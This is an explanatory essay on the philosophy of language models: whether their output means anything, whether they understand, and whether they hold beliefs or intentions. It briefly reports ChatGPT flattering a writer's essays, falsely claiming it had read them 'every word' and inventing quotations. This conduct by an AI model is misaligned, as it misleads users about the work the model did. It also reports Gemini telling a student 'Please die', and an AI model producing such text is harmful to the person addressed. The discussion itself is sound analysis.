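# Whether language models can be rational, stupid or malicious

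## What do we claim when we call a system rational, stupid or malicious?

Language models are computer systems that produce text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People describe them with words they mostly use for each other. They call a model clever or rational when it solves a hard problem, stupid when it fails an easy one, and malicious or evil when it produces a threat. In philosophy, a system must meet certain conditions for these words to apply, such as having beliefs, pursuing goals or bearing someone ill will. Whether any language model meets these conditions is disputed.

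In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini whether a user who wants to wash his car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They all answered "walk". The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

The other answer was harmful. A college student in Michigan was using Gemini, Google's chatbot, for homework on the problems of ageing adults when it sent him a message that called him "a burden on society" and ended "Please die. Please." The Inquirer's *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024) dates the exchange to 13 November 2024. In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, the student's sister says she had never seen anything "quite this malicious". Google called the message one of the "non-sensical responses" that language models sometimes give.

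Someone who calls the car-wash answer stupid may mean only that it is wrong in a way that would embarrass an adult. In the strict sense, they are claiming a fault in how the system thinks or judges, which assumes that it does one or the other. "Malicious" can likewise mean that a person who wrote this would be hostile, or that something wanted this student to suffer. "Rational" can mean that a program picked the best option, or that it picked the option for a good reason. Google and the student's sister could agree about every word on the screen and still disagree about whether the message was malicious. Google called it "non-sensical", which is plainly false as a description of the text, since the sentences are grammatical and the insult is clear. It makes better sense as a denial that anyone meant the message.

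Grammar makes it easy to move from the loose sense to the strict one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" the verb gives ChatGPT the role of an agent, and a reader may then assume an intentional speaker. The paper distinguishes "as-if" descriptions, which use words like "goal" and "memory" to sum up what a system does, from claims that the system really intends or understands something, which need evidence of their own.

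### Four things to judge

People also often fail to distinguish between four things they judge. An output is the text itself, which can be true or false, harmful or harmless, whether or not a mind produced it. A faulty calculator that displays 5 for 2 + 2, for example, has produced a wrong output. A state of mind is a belief, a desire or an intention, and we judge it by asking, for instance, whether the evidence supports the belief. An act is something an agent does on purpose. A character, in the moral sense, is a set of lasting traits, such as carelessness or cruelty, that show across many acts.

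The four verdicts often differ in people. A man who wants to lead a traveller into an ambush may give him accurate directions. A careful doctor may prescribe the drug that the evidence supports and kill a patient who has an unknown allergy, but nobody concludes that her belief was irrational or that she is cruel.

Inferring a lasting trait from one output is especially unreliable with language models. Jo ran the car-wash question on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. The model was never right when given only the question, but it was right 85 per cent of the time when told to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 questions of this type, each with an impossible premise obscured by distracting numbers. In cases where a model had noted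 the flaw but gone along with the plan anyway, it could often supply the relevant common sense once the researchers removed the surrounding task. They had selected the questions because models fail them, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. But the finding about common sense affects what "stupid" would mean here, because failing to apply knowledge is a different fault from lacking it.

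### Irrational and arational

A thing is irrational if the standards of rationality apply to it and it fails them. A person who believes both that it will rain tomorrow and that it will not is irrational. A thing is arational if those standards do not apply to it at all. A stone that rolls onto a road has overlooked no evidence and broken no resolution, and the same goes for the weather and for digestion. (The word has another use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mention the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who in 1991 applied "arational" to certain actions of human beings, who are otherwise quite open to rational criticism.)

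Showing that the car-wash answer was not rational therefore doesn't show that it was irrational. If the system is arational, "walk" is only a defective output, like a wrong reading on a thermometer.

Calling a system stupid or malicious assumes that it can think or has a will. We don't literally call a stone stupid or a landslide malicious, even if the landslide kills many people, because stones don't think and landslides have no will. The opposites of these words don't apply to them either. Someone who tells a worried user that a chatbot is not malicious may therefore mean that it has good intentions, or only that it has no intentions at all, in which case it could still do any amount of harm.

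The answer may differ for the three words. A system might have beliefs that are open to criticism but no desires, in which case it could be irrational but not malicious. Even for humans, philosophers disagree about whether standards of rationality apply to desires and emotions.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how it does this. The network turns each token into a vector, a long row of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from earlier positions in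 the text, and another layer combines and enriches it. After the last block, the network converts the vector into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs.

The weights come from training, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic describe in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In pre-training, developers feed the network the beginnings of documents (books, news articles, code, forum threads) and adjust the weights so that it better predicts what comes next. This teaches more than spelling and grammar. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, the network needs some method of multiplication, and to continue a story about two colleagues competing for the same job, it must track what each of them wants.

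In post-training, developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. They adjust the weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues think the network is still continuing a document, and that post-training has mainly refined its representation of one speaker, the assistant. They say they are unsure how complete this account is.

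Many models write out their working before they answer. A model produces this chain of thought token by token, like any other output, and it becomes part of the text from which the model computes the rest. Developers can also connect a model to tools. The surrounding software treats certain outputs as commands, runs them and adds the results to the text for the next round. Engineers call this arrangement an agent. Freire and colleagues prefer "agentic tool", meaning a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. They define the term so that it does not presuppose human-like intentions or moral responsibility.

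The abilities of language models in late 2026 are very uneven. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra steered a real Toyota Corolla through a course of cones on its second attempt. But in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best of six somewhat earlier models solved only 10.6 per cent of a set of visual puzzles on which three people averaged 96.1 per cent.

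### Which thing would the words describe?

Suppose that something in the Gemini exchange did bear the student ill will. It is far from obvious what that something would be.

The network is the simplest candidate. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects it in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, and Beckmann and Butlin list his reasons. A network, as specified by its design and weights, is an abstract object. It does not change during a conversation, as a conversation partner would. Its behaviour also varies so much between contexts that no single description of its beliefs and aims fits. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because several data centres may share the work of one conversation and one processor may handle many conversations at once.

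Both problems are less serious if the subject is the network as it runs in a single conversation, whichever machines do the computing. Beckmann and Butlin call this a virtual instance. Chalmers favours a similar view, but because a chat service may switch models partway through a conversation, he identifies the subject with the thread of conversation, which continues from one model to the next. He says this thread has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" and calls it a quasi-agent.

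Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that no lasting speaker exists on any of these accounts. A data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and a data centre in Virginia the next, and he thinks only the written record connects the steps. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the record carries over, because at each new token the attention layers draw on vectors that the network computed for all the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading systems, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links. Birch could reply that anyone with the transcript and the weights can compute the same vectors again. The disagreement is then about whether a mind needs a particular causal history or only the right information at the right moment.

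The remaining candidate is the character, the speaker that a model portrays. Marks and colleagues think it risky to attribute beliefs or goals to a network but sensible to attribute them to its assistant character, much as a reader attributes them to people in a story. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, go further and argue that characters plausibly have minds, which arise in the exchange between user and model, because nobody can predict the conversation efficiently without ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Their argument relies on interpretationism, the view that to have attitudes is to behave in ways best explained by ascribing them, but they set aside whether that view is true. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously two mixed options, a character within one conversation and a character across all the conversations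 in which a model portrays it.

The choice of subject affects whether we should call it malicious. The hostile message may be most of the evidence we have about the character in one conversation. For the network, it is one output among an enormous number of harmless ones, and may be no more evidence of malice than a murderer in a novel is evidence that the novelist is malicious.

### Three kinds of reason

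Rationality and verdicts on harmful acts both involve reasons, but "the reason" for an act can mean any of three things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes them using the example of Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into believing she is unfaithful.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act. Othello has no normative reason to kill Desdemona, because she is faithful, and it is doubtful that infidelity could ever count in favour of murder. A motivating reason is the consideration the agent acts on. Othello's is that Desdemona has betrayed him, which is false. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why the act took place, in this case the fact that Othello believes she betrayed him. The belief and the betrayal are easy to confuse, but Othello deliberates about what he thinks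 his wife has done, not about his own state of mind. Most philosophers also hold that normative reasons are facts. On that view, the betrayal Othello sincerely believes in is not a normative reason to kill her, because it did not happen.

In the car-wash case, the user has a decisive normative reason to drive, because the car must be there. The answer "walk" also has an explanation, somewhere in the model's training and computation. It is doubtful whether the model had a motivating reason, meaning a consideration on which it acted. Its text usually mentions the short distance, but *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) presents evidence, preliminary where it concerns the network's internal activity, that the answer may be fixed before the written reasoning begins. If so, the reasoning supports a conclusion that it did not produce. Speaking of a motivating reason also assumes that there is an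 agent who took something to count in favour of walking.

In their strict senses, the three words apply only under certain conditions. The text must mean something to count as advice or a threat. Something must have attitudes, such as believing that the walk is short or wanting the student to suffer. To be irrational, it must also be subject to standards of coherence and evidence. Malice requires ill will, and blame requires that the agent be responsible for what it did. Some theories require less. Stupidity defined as poor performance requires no attitudes, and some definitions of evil don't require ill will.

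## Do a language model's words mean anything, and does it understand them?

If waves happened to leave the shape "Please die" in the sand, the marks might upset a passer-by, but they wouldn't be a threat. So we need to know whether a model's output means anything before we can ask whether its reasoning is bad or its message malicious.

Simpler complaints also depend on the output having meaning. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised the essays extravagantly. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered "I am actually reading them—every word." It had not retrieved them, and it attributed lines to her that she never wrote. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that such criticism presupposes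 that the output has meaning. The answer can be false only if it makes a claim, and the invented lines can misquote Guinzburg only if the output is about her essay.

### What a sentence means and what a speaker means

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice gave an account of speaker meaning, which is what someone means by an utterance on a particular occasion. He argued that a speaker means something by intending to affect what the audience thinks, partly by getting them to recognise that intention. Sentence meaning is what the words themselves mean in a language such as English.

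A message can mean something its sender didn't intend. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who wants to remind his child about a school test, types "Don't forget the test at 4pm" and sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then gives a patient a test at four, she can fairly claim to have followed the message, even though the doctor didn't mean to ask for that.

When Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", then, we can ask whether the sentence has its ordinary meaning without asking whether Claude means anything by it. But Grice hoped to explain the meaning of language itself in terms of what speakers mean, and many philosophers still think that words have meaning only when someone uses them with the right intentions. This leads to a conflict between three claims, each of which looks plausible:

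- Chatbot output is meaningful.
- Output is meaningful only if whatever produced it intended to communicate something.
- Chatbots have no such intentions.

Three claims about language models can't all be true: their output is meaningful, meaning requires an intention to communicate, and they have no such intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the first. Stone and Stojnić reject the second. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third, holding that ChatGPT intends to communicate and that it asserts, asks and commands as people do.

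### Does meaning require intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her hearers, who can all see that it is a cricket bat, would naturally take her to be saying something true, but most people judge that what she said was false. Her intention seems to have determined which kind of bat the sentence was about.

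They then extend the point to all words. A sound or a mark could mean anything in some possible language, so something has to tie a speaker to one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada. The speaker doesn't have to think explicitly about conventions, since small children talk perfectly well without doing so. But her words must express concepts she has, and those concepts must explain why she chose the words.

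According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, language models have nothing like this. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, are designed for efficiency, so many tokens are not units of meaning. Training rewards the network only for predicting tokens, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens follow which. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as words. On this view, people find the output meaningful because they read it as if a competent speaker had produced it, which gives it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning". People can still learn from chatbots because they choose the interpretation that makes an answer relevant. Someone who asks about flying mammals, for example, will take "bat" to mean the animal.

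One step in this argument is weak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that "bat" receives the same vector whichever thing it refers to, but this is true only where the word enters the network. The attention layers then replace that vector with one that depends on the surrounding words, and Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that these later vectors distinguish fine-grained senses of a word. A model therefore separates the animal from the sports equipment, or at least the kinds of text that mention each. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still reply that separating two kinds of text is not the same as referring to an animal.

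Stone and Stojnić think the problem is the demand for intentions, which they say fails even for people. A quiz contestant who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but accidentally says "rats", has said something false and loses the point. The word "rats" had its usual meaning even though she didn't intend to use it. They also discuss the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Hearers take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even when they know that the speaker had Thatcher in mind. Stone and Stojnić infer that rules of language, rather than the speaker's intention, determine what the pronoun refers to. They can explain what "bat" means in Sita's sentence by which of two words with that spelling her mind retrieved. This retrieval is automatic and sometimes goes wrong.

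But these speakers all intended to say something, so the examples show only that words can mean something other than what the speaker intended, not that they can have meaning without any intention. To argue for the latter, Stone and Stojnić rely on the history of the words. A network acquires "racket" from human uses of it and selects it through a mechanism shaped by those uses, whereas a wave that leaves the same letters on a beach has no such history. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves although the program has no intention of following the rules.

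If they are right, the message telling the Michigan student to die had its ordinary English meaning. That doesn't settle whether anything threatened him, because a threat is an act and requires more than a threatening sentence.

### Causal chains and inherited functions

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued for externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate it with a logic student called Luke. He reads a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts the claim to a friend. Although his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel, Luke has said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. He refers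 to Peano because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

Other examples support the same conclusion. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", he is wrong, because his word still refers to beeches. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets could have had matching beliefs about "water" and still been talking about different liquids.

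Mandelkern and Linzen use this against the objection that a model receives only text and so cannot refer to anything beyond text. Luke can refer to Peano without having met him, so the fact that a model has never tasted an apple doesn't show that it can't refer to apples. The strings in its training data also have histories that connect them to apples and mathematicians, even if the model has no access to those histories. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community in the relevant sense. They find the usual arguments against its belonging unconvincing, but they don't claim to have proved that its words refer.

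The best of those arguments comes from Kripke himself. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor, although a causal chain leads back to him. Kripke concluded that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she learned it from. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) draws a similar lesson from Putnam's later work: too many causal chains lead to any word, so a speaker's intention has to single one out. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps no more than a general intention to speak the community's language, and that nobody has shown that models lack it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a different worry, that a history of use may explain how a model's words connect with earlier human words without fully explaining what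 reference is.

Ruth Millikan's theory of meaning also depends on history, but in her theory the history explains what words are for. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this explains why hearts still exist. Similarly, a word's function is what it did that explains why speakers kept using it and hearers kept responding to it. Grindrod (2024) applies this theory to language models in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Earlier defenders of models had tried to show that the models' internal states meet philosophers' conditions for thoughts to have content. Grindrod doubts that they do, but says this is the wrong test for words. Words depend on a linguistic system that exists before any particular user, and a model that draws on this system can produce meaningful words without having thoughts.

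Millikan's theory, as Grindrod applies it, implies that the word "Peano" in a chatbot's answer is meaningful, but that gives no reason to think the chatbot has Peano in mind.

### Meaning as inferential role

According to another family of theories, a word's meaning is its role in reasoning. "And" is the easiest case. Someone who knows that it is cold and that it is wet may infer "It is cold and wet", and from that sentence she may infer either part. A person whose use of "and" follows these rules means *and* by it. In 2022 the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this approach much more broadly. They argued that meanings consist in relations among concepts, and that language models capture many of these relations even though they have never seen the things the words refer to.

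Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a pattern alone does not amount to a meaning. An AND-gate, an electrical component, gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. This matches the pattern for "and" exactly, but the same pattern could just as well describe lamps or switches. It amounts to the concept of conjunction only if it joins claims that can be true or false, and they have already argued that models make no claims. This is a good reply to someone who considers "and" in isolation, but it is less effective against Piantadosi and Hill, who think that the whole web of relations gives each part its content.

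A more general difficulty comes from Kripke's work on rules. Suppose a child has only ever added numbers below 50. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that matches addition for numbers below 50 and gives 5 otherwise. Her past use does not settle which rule she meant. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) treats this as an objection specifically to the idea that meaning is use. The problem applies equally to people and models, so it gives no reason to accept that people mean something by their words and deny that models do.

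Inferential role is also less convincing as an account of meaning for "apple" than for "and", because much of what we do with "apple" is talk about apples. Followers of Kripke and Putnam would say that the inferences leave out the word's connection to the fruit.

### The Chinese Room

Even if a model's sentences are meaningful, the model may not understand them. A parrot can produce an English sentence, and a photocopier can produce a whole book, without understanding the words.

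In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with books of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches the shapes against the rules and passes out other shapes, which Chinese readers take for intelligent answers. The argument runs as follows:

1. The person does everything that a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese.
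2. The person does not understand Chinese.
3. If the person does not understand Chinese, nothing in the room does.
4. So a system can run the program without understanding Chinese.
5. Adding cameras and mechanical arms would only give the person more symbols to process.
6. So no computer understands a language just by running a program, even inside a robot.

The systems reply denies premise 3. It holds that the person is only one part of the arrangement, as a processor is one part of a computer, and that the whole system of person, rules and records understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The person would then be the whole system, but still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the person's head would contain a second system, whose understanding he doesn't share. This dispute is hard to judge, since nobody could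 memorise the billions of weights in a language model, and our intuitions about someone who had may be unreliable.

The robot reply denies premise 5. On this view, the symbols in a machine that sees and acts are connected with things in the world, and this connection makes a difference that the person in the room can't detect. His not knowing what the symbols stand for wouldn't show that the robot lacks understanding, just as one nerve cell's lack of understanding doesn't show that the whole person lacks it.

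### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller put forward a related argument about language models in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the correspondents. Small talk goes well. Then the other correspondent writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, and cannot help. The underlying argument has six steps:

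1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, especially what speakers intend to communicate.
2. The octopus has access only to forms.
3. Nothing can learn this relation from forms alone.
4. So the octopus does not learn what the messages mean.
5. A model that learns only to predict text is in the octopus's position.
6. So such a model does not learn what its text means.

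Piantadosi and Hill deny premise 1, because they locate meaning in relations among concepts. Experiments have challenged premise 3, and van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) discuss several of them in *Large Language Models*. In one, the vectors that networks had learned for colour words were arranged in a way that matched human colour perception. In another, a network trained only on lists of moves in a board game represented the state of the board. Text evidently carries more information about the world than one might expect. But Bender and Koller could reply that representing how colours resemble each other does not by itself connect the word "red" with the colour of a tomato.

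Multimodal models, which developers train on images as well as text, are a reason to deny premise 5, that today's systems are in the octopus's position. The argument was about systems that learn from text alone, and the model that steered a Toyota through a course of cones plainly does more than continue messages. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that images might ground a model's words in something other than text, but adds that the model still reaches the world only through representations that serve particular tasks. Searle would have shared this reservation, since a picture enters the network as more numbers. But light reaches a human brain only as nerve signals, so anyone who thinks the difference matters has to say what a brain does with its signals that a network doesn't do with its numbers.

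The bear example proves little, because people have written so much about bears that a chatbot can give decent advice about them whether or not it knows what a bear is. Mandelkern and Linzen also point out that the octopus argument is about what a system can learn, while theirs is about what its words refer to. The octopus might send a message about bears without understanding it, just as Luke could refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

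### Libraries and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on what people have said and adds nothing of its own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and then present a problem for it.

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the word in every printed copy. The copies have what Lederman and Mahowald call derivative meaning, which they inherit from the original through a causal chain, even if the copying was accidental. If language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, any meaning in their output must be derivative.

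Most of what a model writes is new, so it cannot simply be copying sentences. Lederman and Mahowald use two simple programs to explain how new text could still inherit its meaning. The first copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word still refers, but if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the result would be a row of words and not a sentence, because only luck connects them. The second program replaces the name in an existing sentence with another name. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model inherits its words from human uses and its intelligibility from the text it learned from, so a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

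Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model responds only to statistics. If people used English sentences with the same frequencies but very different meanings, training would produce the same weights. That seems right, but a photocopier would also produce the same marks in both cases, and its copies would have the right meaning in each. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still distinguish a model from a copier, since only the copier leaves the text unchanged.

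The library view has a problem when a model coins a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and went to the guillotine in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is Robespierre, though presumably no earlier text calls him by that name. In a harder task they describe, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names a part of it and uses the name to describe the picture. That part did not exist until the model drew it, so no earlier human use can have connected the name with it. Lederman and Mahowald did not test how reliably models do this, but assume that they can and ask what would follow.

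A defender of the library view must find some human intention from which the new name could inherit its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places to look:

- *The people who rate answers during training.* But models that never had such feedback could probably do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- *The developers.* But a team might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and its text would seem no less meaningful.
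- *The user who wrote the request.* But a random process might happen to generate the same request, with no user behind it.
- *The reader.* Lederman and Mahowald think this the most promising option, but a reader can also make sense of a sentence that the wind has blown in the sand.

It would be simpler to say that the model intended the name for that part of the picture. For an interpretationist, this simplicity is evidence that the model has intentions. (The next section covers whether models have any.) Lederman and Mahowald don't take having intentions as a sign of great intelligence, since they think rabbits and spiders have beliefs and intentions too.

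Stone and Stojnić think the example shows less. Suppose a friend draws a rooster and a frog and announces, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker." She meant to name them the other way round, but the rooster is now called "Ted". The sentence and the drawing determined which animal got the name, rather than her intention, and a model could name the rooster in the same way without any intention. But as with the slip of the tongue, the friend did intend to name something. The example supports the claim that an intention isn't needed to decide which animal gets the name. It leaves more doubt about whether an act of naming could happen with no intention behind it.

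Defenders of the library view could also deny that the new name refers. Grindrod's paper also applies an account by the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished people who establish the use of a name from people who pick it up from them. On Grindrod's reading, a model can pick up names but cannot establish them. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to Robespierre only once people began to use it for him. This reply preserves the library view but is harder to accept because anyone who read GPT-4's description could work out whom it was about.

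### Three kinds of understanding

People who ask whether a model "understands" may have different abilities in mind. Understanding a language means knowing what its sentences mean. Grasping a concept means being able to recognise examples of it and work out what follows when it applies. Understanding why something is so means seeing how one fact explains another, well enough to tell what would have happened if things had been different.

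A person can have one of these without the others. Van Dijk and colleagues mention that people with aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can sometimes still solve logic puzzles or compose music. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches understands the sentence "That's a beech" but has only a limited grasp of the concept. A pupil may know what water and ice are and be able to recite that pipes burst in winter because water expands when it freezes. But if she has no idea whether a pipe full of antifreeze would also burst, she doesn't understand why pipes burst.

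The Chinese Room and the octopus are mainly about understanding a language. They are little help in judging whether a model that writes out a correct proof understands why the theorem holds. In 1950, Alan Turing compared his imitation game, in which a judge questions a hidden machine or person, to an oral examination that shows whether someone really understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion" (Rapaport 2026, *Has AI Succeeded?*). The examiner changes the example and asks what follows. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* similarly tests whether a model can state an abstract rule and, separately, whether it can apply the rule to new values, since models sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

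Van Dijk and colleagues warn against concluding too much from a failed test. We don't usually conclude that a person can't think because she makes a mistake in logic, and a model may fail one wording of a question but pass another. They recommend giving the model several versions of the question and counting how often it succeeds, much as a psychologist would test many people on one item.

### Does it matter whether the understanding is real?

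Van Dijk and colleagues doubt that there is a further question about "real" understanding. If someone fluent in Chinese replaced the person in Searle's room, people outside would notice no difference, and they complain that the argument includes no account of what the fluent speaker has that the other person lacks. We can't observe understanding in other people either. When we see a woman running towards a bus stop, we suppose that she wants to catch the bus, because this explains her running and predicts that she will wave at the driver. They think such descriptions need no justification beyond their usefulness, whether they describe people or language models. Rapaport has a similar view. He allows that models may not be intelligent, but thinks that whether we take them to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is".

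Sceptics reply that the impression of a mind is poor evidence for one. Freire and colleagues call this impression "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Guinzburg had good reason to treat ChatGPT as a reader, because it discussed her essays so fluently, but doing so misled her into expecting it to know essays it had never opened. A pragmatist can accept this, because a description that predicts badly is not useful. Van Dijk and colleagues also allow that scientists may want more from a description than everyday users do, such as a fit with what we know about brains.

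Understanding may not be hidden in the way they suggest. Researchers can record every number in a language model and change them one at a time, which nobody can do with the woman at the bus stop. If the researchers found that an answer about bears came from a stored list of phrases, most people would stop saying that the model understood the question, even if the answer had been useful. This suggests that we care about how an answer comes about as well as how useful it is.

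In practice, the two sides are closer than they sound. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the output means nothing, but they still advise people to read it as if it meant something, and to choose the interpretation they are likely to learn most from. Van Dijk and colleagues would give the same advice but would not call this pretending.

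## Does a language model believe, want or intend anything?

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a train to a conference and mentions that the organisers may move the date. The model writes in its chain of thought that a refundable fare is safer if the date might change, then buys a refundable ticket for £120 instead of a non-refundable one for £80. Most people would say that the model believed the date might change, wanted to protect the traveller's money and intended to get a ticket she could cancel.

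Beliefs, desires and intentions are attitudes, meaning mental states directed at a content, such as *the date may change*. They differ in what counts as a mistake. In her book *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the detective's record because it ought to fit the world, while a desire or an intention is like the shopping list because its point is to make the world fit it.

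### Four theories and one ticket

For interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, the booking agent has attitudes if ascribing them is the best way to explain and predict what it does. A single purchase shows very little, because different attitudes could explain it. The model might have believed that the date could change and wanted to save money, or believed that refundable tickets come with better seats and wanted the traveller to be comfortable. An interpretationist would therefore vary the request, to see whether the model buys the £80 ticket if the traveller says the date is fixed, and whether it stops paying extra if she says her employer will cover any loss. On this view, if one short list of beliefs and desires predicts the results, the model has those beliefs and desires, whatever its inner workings. Davidson also thought that an interpreter must find the system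 largely rational, as the next section discusses.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe the date may change is to be disposed to act as if it may. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat this view as a close relative of interpretationism, but dispositionalism handles partial cases more easily. A model might say "yes" when asked whether the date may change, and choose a hotel with free cancellation, yet never check the conference website. A dispositionalist can say that the model half fits the pattern of someone with the belief, without having to decide whether it has the belief. For the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, the pattern also includes dispositions to feel, such as surprise on learning that the date was never in doubt, and nobody knows whether a language model has any of those.

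Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a belief or desire requires an inner state that carries its content and plays the right causal role. They would look inside the network for a state that represents *the date may change*, alter it and see whether the model now buys the cheaper ticket. If the model buys refundable tickets only because most of the bookings in its training data were refundable, then a belief that the date may change did not lead to the purchase, however sensible the purchase was. Whether a model has beliefs and desires on this view depends largely on what counts as the right role. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds it hard to deny that agents built on language models meet Fodor's conditions for having them, but accepts that psychofunctionalists, who define the role by the details of human psychology, may deny that these agents have beliefs and desires.

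According to a fourth group of views, real attitudes require consciousness. John Searle held that a state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. It need not be conscious at every moment, since a sleeping traveller still believes that her train leaves at nine. On Searle's view, the purchase involved a belief only if the system is capable of experience. Its bookings cannot show whether it is, because a system without experience might buy the same tickets. Looking inside the network would help only if we already knew which processes produce experience.

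### Shanahan's case for caution

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London thinks we should be slow to use words like "believes" for language models. He imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and then asks a chatbot. Both answer "Burundi". Bob knows that Alice is asking and what she wants to find out, and he could look up the answer or argue about it. The network at the core of the chatbot has computed that "Burundi" is a likely continuation. Shanahan thinks that knowing this is different from knowing where Burundi is. For example, someone can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "Twinkle, twinkle, little" isn't a claim that anyone could know to be true.

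The nursery rhyme shows that knowing which words follow others is different from knowing facts about the world. But a network could have both kinds of knowledge, because representing where countries are might be the best way to predict sentences about them. Shanahan answers that, whatever mechanisms the network has developed, it can't check its words against the world. He thinks something counts as a belief about the world only if its holder can revise it in response to evidence from the world.

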